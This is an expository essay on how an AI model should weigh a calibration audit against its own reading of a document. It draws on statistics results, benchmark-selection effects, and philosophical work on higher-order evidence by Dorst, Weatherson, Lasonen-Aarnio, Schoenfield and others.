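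A patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people exactly like them. Earlier researchers proved that no method can give one for every possible population unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average. The proof applies when patients are described in so much detail that no two match. The data then include nobody exactly like the next patient, so we can't rule out that this patient is an exception unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly.

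Barber and colleagues proved that a much weaker guarantee is hardly any easier to achieve. Suppose a method must be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude solution is to make the ranges wide enough to be right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 5%. They showed that no method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes groups drawn to contain the very patients for whom the method fails. Useful guarantees become possible again for a limited collection of groups, such as bands of age and sex chosen in advance.

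In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) proved a related result for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is right. Suppose the true probability of a right answer is exactly 80% for every question, and no two questions are alike. Even a million marked answers would look the same if the model were instead certain to get 80% of the questions right and the others wrong, with no visible pattern. A method that assumes nothing has to allow for both possibilities. Barber's formula implies that an interval that contains the true probability 95% of the time must be at least 87.5 points wide on average, however many answers the auditors collect.

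This limit doesn't justify ignoring the audit and staying at 95%, because the model has no assumption-free guarantee for that figure either. Barber rules out certainty about a single case without assumptions. If we assume that the model does about equally well on pages that look alike, an audit can support a useful estimate for the treaty page, though the data can't prove that this page isn't an exception.

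### Repeated answers and known probabilities

Barber's result also holds only if no question is asked twice. Suppose the model answers each question twice, independently. If it has an 80% chance of being right on every page, it should be right both times on 64% of pages. If half the pages are sharp and it is always right on those, but has a 60% chance on the smudged half, it should be right both times on (1.0² + 0.6²)/2, or 68%, of pages. The 4-point difference equals the grouping loss of 0.04. Measuring the share of pages it gets right both times with a standard error of one point would take about two thousand pages.

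*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) generalizes this idea by describing predictors that estimate how the true probabilities are spread within a group, and checks them using several labels for each case. ("Higher-order calibration" is unrelated to higher-order evidence.) Such a predictor might estimate that half the scanned dates are certain and half are 60% likely to be right, but it still wouldn't show which half the treaty is in.

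Dai and colleagues could test this approach because they knew the true probabilities in their artificial worlds. With only a few labels per case, a predictor could closely match the spread of the labels but still be far from the spread of the true probabilities. More labels per case narrowed the gap.

Each memo in their benchmark, ProbabilityBench, gives only some of the facts that determine whether a simulated company will default. To find the true probability of default, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the hidden states that fit the memo and calculate what share of that total leads to default. For one healthcare company with strong cash flow and limited access to refinancing, the true probability is 12.3%. The average over all companies is 21.1%, so a model that always answered 21.1% would be calibrated but would overstate this company's risk by almost nine percentage points.

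Dai and colleagues score models by KL divergence, which measures how far a stated probability is from the true one and is zero only if they are equal. Stating 80% for every page, sharp or smudged, would score about 0.16. They found that examples with known outcomes did not always help. In a simulation of peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with fifty, while a more specialised model, Jev, improved from 0.248 to 0.203.

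They also found that even the true probabilities seemed to have some multicalibration error when estimated from samples, at every sample size they tried. The estimate takes the largest discrepancy across roughly fifty groups and ten bands of confidence, so anyone searching for badly calibrated groups will find a discrepancy by chance.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

A calibrated model may also fail to distinguish between different answers to the same question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia and colleagues simulate a predictor whose confidence depends only on how hard each question is, not on the answer. It does well by the usual measures, with a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but it would give 1871 and 1877 the same confidence as answers to the same question.

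They then tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 language models, all now old, using four sets of factual questions. They reworded the instructions in ten ways to see whether confidence stayed the same when the answer did. They also drew ten answers to each question to see whether confidence stayed the same for answers with the same meaning and changed for answers with different meanings. Most methods gave stable confidence when the answer stayed the same, but most, including asking the model how sure it was, did badly at giving different confidence when the answer changed. On a scale where the simulation's perfect predictor scores 1, stated confidence scored 0.03 on one set of science questions.

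This matters for the treaty because the two states can't have first signed it in both 1871 and 1877. If the model would have given 95% to whichever year it came up with, then its 95% mostly reflects how easy the question looked. In that case, the audit's hit rate at that level measures how often the model is right on questions that look equally easy, and neither figure depends much on how well the page supports 1871 in particular.

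### What the average justifies

Suppose the model knows that half the pages in its group were sharp and half smudged, but doesn't know which kind the treaty page is. Its confidence in 1871 should be 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%, even though no answer in the group has a true probability of 80%. Any other figure s would add (s − 0.8)² to the expected Brier score. The right confidence is still 80% if the model knows nothing about how the true probabilities are spread, as long as it has no reason to think the treaty answer is more or less likely to be correct than the rest of the group.

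The spread matters only if the model has time to find out more before deciding whether to print the date. If every page gave the model an 80% chance of being right, checking how sharp the treaty page is would not change its confidence. If the pages are of two kinds, checking would move its confidence to 100% or 60%.

The model may have good grounds for placing the treaty in the better half. If the auditors recorded how sharp each page was, and the treaty page is sharp by the same standard, the model should use the hit rate for sharp pages. If it relied on its own certainty instead, it would put all hundred answers in the better half, because it was equally certain of each. Its Brier score would then be 0.20, worse than the 0.1825 it had at 95%.

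## How the choice of test questions affects the result

All the hit rates reported so far depend on which questions the auditors chose. With harder questions, the same model would have got fewer right and could have looked more overconfident, even though its judgement was no worse.

### Changing the mix

Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every answer, and is right on 60% of hard questions and 95% of easy ones. Its overall hit rate depends on how common each kind of question is:

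overall hit rate = (share hard × 0.60) + (share easy × 0.95).

| | Hard | Easy | Hit rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 50% | 50% | 77.5% | 17.5 points |
| Everyday use | 10% | 90% | 91.5% | 3.5 points |

A model that lowered its confidence in all its everyday answers to the audit's 77.5% would be 14 points underconfident. Reweighting avoids this mistake by keeping the two measured hit rates but replacing each question type's share of the audit with its share of everyday use.

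Reweighting works only if the model does as well on each kind of question in use as it did in the audit. For a belief held at 95%, each kind of question should be weighted by its share of the answers given at 95%, rather than of all questions, because a model may reach that level less often on hard questions. It must also be possible to tell hard questions from easy ones without looking at whether the model got them right.

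Even then, as with the sharp and smudged pages, the 91.5% average is the right confidence only for a question that the model can't identify as hard or easy.

### Miscalibrated but not irrational

Auditors can distort the result much more by choosing questions based on whether the answers turned out to be right. In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst (2020) describes a trick test that starts with claims a perfectly rational person holds at 80% confidence, 80% of which are true, and removes the true ones. The person is then 80% confident in every remaining claim and wrong about all of them, although each opinion is as reasonable as before.

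Psychologists often infer from poor calibration that people are irrationally overconfident. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, objects that researchers measure how confident people were and what share of the answers were right, but not how confident it would have been rational for each person to be, given their evidence. The inference is sound only if there is reason to expect that rational opinions would have been calibrated on that particular test.

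A coherent person, like Dawid's forecaster, expects to be calibrated. But the researchers may know things that this person doesn't, such as how they picked the questions.

Sometimes everyone can see in advance that a rational person will be miscalibrated. Dorst imagines an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. The rational confidence that any given toss will land heads is 60%, but either all ten will land heads or none will. An audit could have the same problem if forty of its questions came from one misprinted almanac.

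Dorst also states when the inference does work. Take the claims q₁ to qₙ that a person holds at 80%, and let R be the average confidence that it would be rational for that person to have in them. The researchers' own probabilities must satisfy

P(qᵢ | R = x) = x,

so that they would defer to the rational opinions if they knew them. They must also treat the claims as independent, so that, given R, learning whether some are true doesn't affect their view of the others. The misprinted coins violate this condition, because the first toss settles the rest.

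In a 2021 draft of *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst gives an example in which researchers begin by thinking that R, the rational confidence in a person's 80% claims, is equally likely to be 60%, 61% and so on up to 99%. They count the person as substantially overconfident if R is below 75%. They then learn that 70% of the person's fifty 80% claims were true. If both conditions hold, their probability that the person is substantially overconfident should rise from 37.5% to 78%. But if they also know that the person got only half of the whole test right, and so expect ten points fewer right answers than R would suggest, the same 70% should lower that probability from 37.5% to 22%, because they would expect that result from a rational person on a hard test.

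This reversal depends on the assumption that a low score on the whole test isn't itself a sign of bad reasoning. Dorst argues that on questions with two options it usually isn't, because overconfident people tend to choose the answer a rational person would but are too confident in it. The assumption is less plausible for a model reading scans, which may get a date wrong by misreading a clear page.

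### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and many take it as evidence that people don't adjust enough for difficulty.

Dorst tested 200 US residents. He listed all 190 possible pairs of the 20 most populous US cities, gave each participant 20 pairs at random, and asked which city in each pair had more people and how confident they were, from 50% to 100%. Afterwards, he called a question hard if less than 75% of the answers to it were right and easy if more than 75% were.

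| City pairs | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% |

Dorst grouped the hard pairs, where the gap is 30 points, because people had done badly on them. Grouping questions this way would produce some gap even if everyone were rational. To show this, Dorst simulated a woman called Bianca, who reads each coin's exact bias from its markings, guesses how it will land and gives the bias as her confidence. She is perfectly calibrated over all the simulated tests. But her average confidence was 72.7% in tests where 60% of her guesses were right, and only 77% in tests where 90% were right. A low score comes partly from coins that were hard to call and partly from bad luck, and she can adjust her confidence only for the hard coins.

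Luck alone doesn't explain the results for the cities. The measured curves were flatter than Bianca's, so Dorst added random errors to her confidence. The fit improved, but the errors had to be what he calls worryingly large, and only 183 of eight million simulated tests had a hit rate of 51.5% or less, compared with the real rate of 45.2% on the hard pairs. Dorst then allowed for a person's evidence about cities to mislead them in the same direction across many questions, like the misprinted coins. This version produced such low scores more easily and needed smaller errors, but he acknowledges that he chose to apply it only after seeing the data. The study gives good reason not to treat the hard-easy effect as proof of irrationality, but it is much weaker evidence that the participants were rational.

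In language models, at least, sorting doesn't fully explain the effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all now old, partly with questions whose difficulty was fixed in advance. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and current age. The model guessed the person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability averaged 9.6%. On the easier versions, the models tended to be underconfident.

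The models didn't adjust their confidence enough to the margin they were given. Selection can't explain this, because nobody chose the questions by their outcomes, and neither can bad luck, because the models' confidence was compared with the true probability. Some models came close to adjusting enough. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence keeps pace with difficulty and 1 means it doesn't respond at all. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 0.17, and ordinary chat models averaged 0.73.

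### Do representative questions remove overconfidence?

Dorst took the idea of random city pairs from an older dispute. In the 1990s, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Juslin and others argued that experimenters had created much of the measured overconfidence by picking unusual questions. They found that overconfidence shrank when they used a representative sample of questions from a natural domain, such as all the large cities in a country.

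One of Dorst's pairs shows why this might happen. Seattle is probably better known than San Jose, but San Jose has more people. Fame is a reasonable guide to a city's population, so someone who relies on it will be right about most pairs, but they will score badly on a quiz made up largely of exceptions.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky replied in 1996 that their disagreement with Gigerenzer was about norms. In a passage Dorst quotes, they insist that probability judgements should be calibrated and complain that Gigerenzer seems unwilling to hold them to any such standard. Lyle Brenner questioned whether overconfidence could be dismissed as a statistical artefact of random errors in people's stated confidence. Dorst cites Brenner and concedes that someone who makes such errors is not fully rational.

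Dorst's own results also count against the strongest version of Gigerenzer's view. Dorst drew his pairs at random, and people were still 11.8 points overconfident overall. Representative sampling prevents one kind of distortion, but it may not eliminate overconfidence.

### Judging the past and deciding what to think next

The model that read the treaty doesn't need to settle whether it was irrational. Dorst's slogan in the 2021 draft is "Use calibration for deliberation, not for evaluation". A calibration score shows how wrong someone's past judgements were, which helps them do better, but it is a flawed guide to how rational those judgements were. In one of Dorst's examples, Georgie is confidently wrong about geography because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook. She isn't to blame, but if she sees that she got half the test wrong, she should be less sure of the next thing she remembers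 from that book.

So even if the model's 80 errors were reasonable, that doesn't justify its 95% confidence in its answer about the treaty. The justification depends on whether the cause of those errors could also have affected that answer.

Dorst uses his cases to show that miscalibration can be innocent, but they also differ in what someone should believe afterwards. If the coin from the urn of misprinted coins lands tails once, it must be double-tailed, so the rational confidence in heads drops from 60% to zero. In another case, a coin known to be 60% biased towards heads lands heads only 30 times in 100 through very bad luck, and the rational confidence in heads on the next toss is still 60%. The person taking the trick test also has no reason to change their mind about a new claim, because the tester removed every question that person had got right.

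Selection of this kind could have produced the treaty audit's figure. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gave 1,600 answers at 95% confidence, 1,520 of them right and 80 wrong. The auditors kept all 80 wrong answers, because they found them interesting, and a random 320 of the right ones. They would report 320 right out of 400, or 80%, as in the treaty audit. If they also reported how they had chosen the answers, anyone could correct the figure by counting each right answer as 4.75, which restores the 1,520 right answers and the 95% hit rate. If they didn't, no one could detect the problem from the marked answers alone.

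The model therefore can't use the 80% without information about how the auditors chose their questions. That information has to show that they didn't choose questions because the model had failed them, or at least how strongly they favoured such questions. The questions don't need to be a perfectly random sample of everything the model might be asked.

### Tests built from failures

Several well-known tests of language models favor questions that models get wrong. One of them is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam's developers tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers. On the finished exam, most of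 the models tested had calibration errors above 70%. GPT-4o, for example, got 2.7% of the questions right and had an error of 89%. (These errors are root-mean-square figures, which give extra weight to large gaps.) A model would be wrong to conclude from such a result that its confident answers to ordinary questions are nearly always wrong.

*Humanity's Last Exam* says models that score so low on its questions should recognise their uncertainty. This is partly fair, because a model can lower its confidence when a question looks hard, as one about closed syllables in the Tiberian pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew does. But the model can't tell from the question that contributors had to discard any that models answered correctly, including some that looked just as hard. The calibration error doesn't separate the effect of this selection from the model's failure to notice difficulty.

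Choosing questions that models have got wrong doesn't always produce a hard test. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They tried each initial question four times on each of five models, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts was wrong. If each attempt had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a question would pass this filter 64% of the time. With a 99.9% chance, it would pass only 2% of the time. The filter therefore removes nearly all the questions that models almost never get wrong, but keeps many that they usually get right.

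The five best models in the published results answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question, the models averaged 85.8%. The exam measures consistency, but auditors could also ask the models how confident they are in each answer. They would then have trouble reweighting the results to match everyday use, because the exam would contain almost none of the easiest everyday questions, and reweighting can't show how accurate a model is on questions it wasn't asked.

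The effect of the selection also changes over time. A question that one of the five models got wrong in spring 2026 may be trivial for a model released in the autumn, so an audit of the newer model would be less distorted. But Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If the organisers add these to the exam, the distortion will return.

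### The same confidence on two tests

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, gave 11 small models two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. TruthfulQA consists of questions written adversarially, so that common misconceptions lead to wrong answers. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, which is worse than guessing.

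Accuracy was lower on TruthfulQA than on ARC-Challenge, but the models' stated confidence hardly reflected this. Median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, so calibration error rose by about as much as accuracy fell. Gemma3-4B's accuracy fell 31.4 points, from 72.6% to 41.2%, while its expected calibration error rose 31.7 points, from 22.4% to 54.1%. When a model's confidence changes this little with its accuracy, a calibration audit mostly measures how hard the questions are.

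Shen also checked whether a confidence threshold chosen on one test would work on the other. For five of the models, Shen used ARC-Challenge to find a threshold above which no more than 20% of answers were wrong, then applied it to TruthfulQA. There, the error rate above the threshold exceeded 20% for all five models, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. An audit result can therefore be badly wrong for a different kind of question, though this test doesn't show that larger models would fail as badly.

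Even the order of the options can change the result. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A program that always chose the first option, without reading the question, would have scored 100% on that version and 24.8% after Shen shuffled the options. If the program had also stated 90% confidence every time, an audit would have found it underconfident by 10 points before the shuffle and overconfident by about 65 points after it.

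## Whether the evidence already weighed makes the audit irrelevant

Even if the auditors chose their questions fairly and it is clear which group of past answers the treaty answer belongs with, someone could still object that the model doesn't need the audit because it has read the page. A colleague who knows only that the model answered 1871 would want to know how often such answers are right. But the model also has the evidence behind the answer, and perhaps anyone who has that evidence can ignore the record of whoever judged it.

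### Judgement and evidence

The objection relies on what philosophers call screening off. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes the idea from Reichenbach and illustrates it with a detective. A suspect's fingerprints at the scene are evidence of guilt, because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there at the time of the crime, the fingerprints add nothing. In general, Z screens off Y from X if Y makes X more likely, but makes no difference once Z is known:

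P(X | Y) > P(X), but P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z).

In the treaty case, let q be the claim that the two states signed the treaty in 1871. Let E be the page and whatever else the model knows about the treaty, J the fact that the model judged q true based on E, and A the audit result.

It isn't obvious how the model should combine E and J. J looks like evidence for q, since anyone who trusts the model would treat it that way. But the model made the judgement only because of the page, so if it added J to E it would seem to count the page twice. Nor can it simply ignore the page. Weatherson describes two ways out. One is that judgements screen evidence:

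P(q | J, E) = P(q | J).

On this view, once the model has judged, the page has no further force, and everything depends on how good the model's judgements are. The audit therefore governs. The other is that evidence screens judgements:

P(q | E, J) = P(q | E).

The audit measures how reliable the model's judgement is. If that judgement adds nothing to the evidence already weighed, the model can ignore the audit.

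Invented figures help compare the two. Suppose that 1871 and 1877 were equally likely beforehand, and that the page, correctly weighed, makes one of them 95% likely. Suppose also that the model correctly identifies which year such a page favours five times in six. Its answers will then be right 5/6 × 0.95 + 1/6 × 0.05, or 80%, of the time, as in the audit. Before the audit, everyone assumed that the model always identified the favoured year.

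| | Confidence in 1871 before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge of the page, if it favours 1871 | 95% | 95% |
| A perfect judge of the page, if it favours 1877 | 5% | 5% |
| A colleague who knows only that the model answered 1871 | 95% | 80% |

For a perfect judge who has already weighed the evidence, the audit doesn't change the probability that the belief is true. For a colleague who knows only the model's judgment, the audit lowers that probability from 95% to 80%.

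In this example, evidence screens judgements but not vice versa. If the colleague learned that the page favours 1877, their confidence in 1871 would fall from 80% to 5%, whatever the model had judged. Weatherson also concludes that judgements don't screen evidence, and argues that this undermines Elga's view of disagreement and Christensen's view of higher-order evidence, because both depend on the claim that they do.

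But a defender of the audit can rely on a weaker claim, that the model can misjudge a page even with the page in front of it. The model can use the page only by weighing it, and the audit, which measured how well it does that, found that it misjudges one page in six.

### Evidence that entails the year

The case for ignoring the audit is clearest when the evidence leaves no room for doubt. Suppose the document records that the states signed the treaty in the year after a certain king died, and the model knows that he died in 1870. Together these facts entail that the states signed it in 1871. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Lasonen-Aarnio's *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (2013), gives an argument about the hypoxic pilot that also applies here.

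1. The model's evidence entails that the year was 1871.
2. After the audit, its total evidence still entails this.
3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
4. So after the audit, rationality still requires the model to believe that the year was 1871.

If rationality also requires the model to become less sure, then the model can satisfy one requirement only by violating another.

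The first premise is given in the story. The second holds because the audit only adds to what the model knows, and adding premises to a valid argument can't make it invalid. The third explains why the model was right to be sure before the audit. Lasonen-Aarnio therefore gives up the requirement to become less sure and concludes that a belief can be rational even if there is strong evidence that it isn't. Christensen keeps both requirements and accepts that they conflict. He thinks someone in this position can't be fully rational but does best to lower their confidence.

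The third premise seems the easiest to doubt. Schwarz's *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality* gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, it is true in all possible circumstances, so any evidence entails it. Yet no proof was known when he wrote, and it would have been irrational to insist that it was true. Perhaps, then, rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails only when they can see that it does, and the audit calls into question the model's ability to see this.

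A defender of the argument could rightly reply that anyone can see that the year after 1870 was 1871. But the model surely gets far more than 80% of such sums right, so the audit's 80% is the wrong figure to use here. The conflict is real only for deductions that the model often gets wrong, and the third premise is least secure for those deductions.

Most evidence doesn't entail the belief it supports. A blurred page only makes 1871 likely, so one could say that the audit is more evidence, and that the page and the audit together support 1871 less strongly than the page alone. Lasonen-Aarnio has some sympathy with this view but sees two difficulties. First, it isn't clear that the audit changes how strongly the total evidence supports the claim (the perfect judge's 95% didn't change). Second, some evidence can't be handled this way. If you learn that you have taken a drug that makes people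 adjust their beliefs badly in response to new evidence, you have reason to distrust any adjustment you make in response to that news.

She thinks any rule about what to believe faces the same difficulty. Even if a chart gave the right response to every possible situation, a trustworthy oracle could say that the chart is wrong about your situation. If such testimony always counts against a belief, it seems no chart could be correct.

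Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that nobody has shown this story is possible. Once the oracle speaks, you are in a new situation, for which the chart may give a different response. Conee compares this to a theory that correctly identifies something a person isn't thinking about. You can't refute the theory by mentioning that thing to the person, because that puts them in a situation the theory didn't describe.

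Conee also points out that a theory of what makes beliefs justified needn't be simple enough for anyone to follow. This defends the theory, but it doesn't help a model decide how confident to be about the treaty.

### Two ways of keeping the belief

Philosophers who think the model may stay at 95% disagree about what else it should believe. Steadfasters think that if the model weighed the page correctly, it should also believe that it did, while level-splitters think it should doubt that the page supports 1871.

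Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, defends a thesis that favours the steadfast view: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." He starts from the claim that akrasia, which here means holding a belief while thinking that one shouldn't, is irrational. Suppose the page requires high confidence in 1871, but the model thinks that it requires low confidence. If the model is highly confident anyway, it is akratic. If it isn't, it lacks the confidence that the page requires. Either way, something about its overall state is irrational, so it can't rationally hold the mistaken view. Titelbaum infers that when two people disagree about the same evidence, whoever judged it correctly should keep their view.

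Claire Field argues against this thesis in *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017). A belief can be both rational and mistaken, and this platitude seems to hold for any subject, including rationality itself.

Titelbaum restricts the thesis to truths that people can know without observation. Someone who misreads what Frank wrote on a napkin can wrongly think it states a requirement of rationality without being irrational. In the treaty example, a model that mistakes a 7 for a 1 is like the person who misread the napkin. Titelbaum's thesis may protect the model's inference from the text on the page to a date, but not its reading of the digits, which may be where most of the model's errors came from.

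Another argument for steadfastness starts with Schwarz's point that 23 times 17 is 391 in all possible circumstances, so by the laws of probability nothing can count as evidence that it isn't. How strongly a body of evidence supports a claim also seems to be the same in all possible circumstances. If so, an ideally rational believer can never have misleading evidence about that support.

Declan Smithies holds a similar view, but thinks that what people should believe depends on the standard in use. In a comment on Schwarz's post, he says that someone who weighed the evidence correctly should keep their belief by ideal standards, but by standards suited to fallible thinkers, they should often set that evidence aside when they learn that they may have misjudged it. He adds that people who aim at the ideal are liable to be less rational than people who follow standards they can reliably meet.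 Schwarz would go further, since he thinks that even someone with a perfect memory shouldn't trust it if they have strong evidence that it has been tampered with.

Weatherson prefers to split the levels, and argues for this by analogy with ethics. Frances correctly believes that it is right to lie to prevent a murder, but Kantian professors give her excellent reasons to think that lying is always wrong. Then a man with an axe comes to the door, looking for her flatmate. Weatherson thinks Frances should lie, and should also believe that she is doing wrong. If what people should do can differ from what they should believe they should do, he argues, then what they should believe may also differ from what they should believe they should believe.

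Weatherson also has to explain why a doctor who has been awake for 36 hours shouldn't write a prescription without checking it. Christensen says the doctor should be less confident in the dose. Weatherson says doctors have a duty of care, and perhaps may prescribe a drug only if they know that they know it is appropriate. The doctor could then be fully entitled to believe the dose is right, but not to act on that belief.

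Weatherson supports this with the case of Helen, who has been on duty for 12 hours, a stage at which doctors tend to be too cautious. She thinks a drug is probably right for her patient, but that she should order tests first because it might do harm. If she corrected for her supposed overcaution, she would skip the tests, which Weatherson calls a horrible breach of good practice. However, it could be reasonable for Helen to become more confident in the drug and still order the tests, given the possible harm. Weatherson himself uses this kind of distinction between belief and action to explain the case of the sleepless doctor.

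A duty of care also can't explain why it would be foolish to bet on the audited answers. If the model staked 9 coins to win 1 on each of the 400 answers it gave at 95% confidence, it would expect to gain about 200 coins. It would actually win 320 and lose 720, a net loss of 400, even though no patient is at risk. Weatherson could reply that he recommends high confidence only in the answers for which the model weighed the evidence correctly. But the model bet on all 400 because it thought it had weighed the evidence correctly every time.

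### "1871, but my evidence may not support it"

The steadfast view is open to the obvious complaint that it is dogmatic. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Kelly doesn't think dogmatism in such cases is always irrational, and dismissing a warning isn't always foolish. But a model that dismissed the audit because it had judged the page correctly would be making the pilot's bad argument.

Level-splitters avoid this complaint because they take the warning seriously as evidence about the model's reasoning. But the resulting combination of beliefs sounds absurd. The philosopher Richard Feldman imagines a student who says, of some claim T, "T, but my overall evidence does not support T." If the student is right about the evidence, they have no good reason to assert T.

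Weatherson answers that the second half is false in the cases that matter. The student has good evidence for T, but also misleading evidence that this evidence is poor. Each half of the statement is therefore well supported, although the two can't both be true and reasonable. He thinks Feldman can object only by holding that a justified belief must be knowable but need not be known, and sees no reason to accept that position.

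A mild mismatch of this kind seems harmless. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, Chloe looks at a clock with no markings, whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20 minutes past, but she can't see this exactly, so she should be most confident in 20, somewhat less in 19 and 21, and so on. She can work out that her confidence in 20 is right if the hand is at 20 and too high if it is at 19 or 21, so she knows it may be too high but can't be too low. Several philosophers think she should leave that confidence unchanged, although others deny that people can be uncertain about their evidence in this way.

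The treaty audit is harder for level-splitters to accommodate, because it measured how often the model's answers were true, not how often its evidence supported them. The model answered 1871, so its answer is right if and only if the year was 1871, and the laws of probability require it to be equally confident in both claims. It can't be 95% confident in 1871 and only 80% confident that it answered correctly. It can stay 95% confident in 1871 while doubting that its evidence supports that answer, but it must then hold that the answer is more likely to be right than its record suggests, which is the same claim that made the steadfast view look dogmatic.

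### Judging the judgement

Those who want the model to respond to the audit also face an objection. Weatherson argues that if a judgement replaces the evidence behind it, then the model's revised judgement replaces the first one, and its judgement about the revised one replaces that in turn. The series never ends, so the model is left with no evidence it can use.

One way to stop the series is to allow only judgements that would survive reflection. Weatherson's counterexample is a baseball forecaster who knows that they are slightly overconfident. When their confidence is x, it should be

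y = x + sin(2πx)/50.

For example, when the forecaster is 75% confident, they should be 73% confident. The only levels that need no correction are 0%, 50% and 100%. A forecaster limited to those levels would have to be either certain or completely undecided about each game, even when a strong team plays a weak one. If they kept correcting the corrected figure, their confidence would drift towards 50%.

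Another way is to correct the first judgement but not the correction itself, though Weatherson sees no good reason to stop there. He imagines someone who has made mistakes in simple sums, but who also greatly overestimates how likely she is to have made one. She knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and nothing else. If she corrects for her tendency to make mistakes, she will be less sure that there are four pieces of fruit. If she then corrects for her overestimate, she will be more sure again. Weatherson thinks she should believe that there are four.

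An audit does give a reason to stop correcting, because its 80% figure justifies correcting only the model's first answers. Similarly, if the woman with the fruit has a record of how often her sums are right when she feels this sure, that record already reflects both of her faults. Weatherson's argument works against the principle that judgements screen evidence, but not against applying a record to the kind of answer it covers.

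### Counting both

Kelly once leaned towards the steadfast view, at least for disagreements, but later defended the more moderate total evidence view. On this view, what people should believe depends both on their original evidence and on what they have learned about how they and others judged it.

In Weatherson's discussion of disagreement, two equally reliable people study the same evidence, and one judges a claim true while the other judges it false. If their judgements cancel out, the evidence can still favour one answer. Even so, the person who judged correctly should perhaps be less sure than before.

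For the treaty, this suggests that if the page favours 1871, the model's confidence in that year should be between 80% and 95%. If the page favours 1877, its confidence in 1871 should be well below 80%, because the page counts against 1871 however the model interpreted it. Treating these cases differently is attractive because the model did better in one than in the other.

However, the view leaves open how much weight each kind of evidence should get, and probability theory gives little help. A perfect judge of the page stays at 95%, and someone who knows only the model's answer goes to 80%, but the calculation gives no reason to choose a figure in between. The model also can't give the page its proper weight without weighing it again, using the same ability that the audit put in doubt.

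### Following a plan and trying to follow it

It is puzzling that the audit should lower the model's confidence at all if correct weighing would have served it better. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, examines this puzzle using the pilot. On Sunday, safely at home, the pilot considers what she should believe if Monday's instruments give certain readings, E. Let G be the claim that there is enough fuel. Her reasoning on Monday can't affect the fuel tank, so

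P(G | E) = P(G | E, and she is impaired on Monday) = 0.99.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that, under certain conditions, people maximise the expected accuracy of their beliefs by conditionalizing on what they learn, which Roush's rule also requires. By this standard, the pilot should remain 99% confident on Monday even after learning that she is at risk. Christensen has suggested that the warning works differently once she can say "I am impaired now", but Schoenfield argues that this doesn't change the result.

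One might reply that nobody thinks rationality requires believing all truths and no falsehoods, even though that would be more accurate still. Schoenfield answers that this rule would require people to respond to information they don't have, while the steadfast view requires only that they respond properly to information they do have. That requirement can still hold even if people often can't meet it. Many parents can't judge their child's musical talent fairly, but that doesn't make their opinions of it rational.

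Schoenfield's solution is to distinguish a good plan to conform to from a good plan to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with someone who has to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late. If they were sure to carry out their plan, the best plan would be to leave at 10:30. Since they aren't, they should plan to leave at 10.

The treaty figures show the same contrast. If the model always gave 95% confidence to the year the page really favours, its average Brier score would be 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025, or 0.0475. If it tries to do this but misjudges one page in six, it scores the audit's 0.1825, or 0.16 if it lowers its confidence to 80%. The steadfast plan scores by far the best if carried out without error, but a model with this record does better by planning to use 80%.

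According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sophie Horowitz objects that if we judge plans by their results, "have a sandwich before reasoning" could be an excellent plan, though it is not a principle of rational belief. She also points out that the best plan may differ from person to person, so this approach can't provide a general defence of responding to such evidence. The second point matters less for an audit, because an audit covers only one model.

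### Treating reasoning as an instrument

Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, asks whether we could avoid the conflict with standard probability theory by treating our reasoning like any other instrument.

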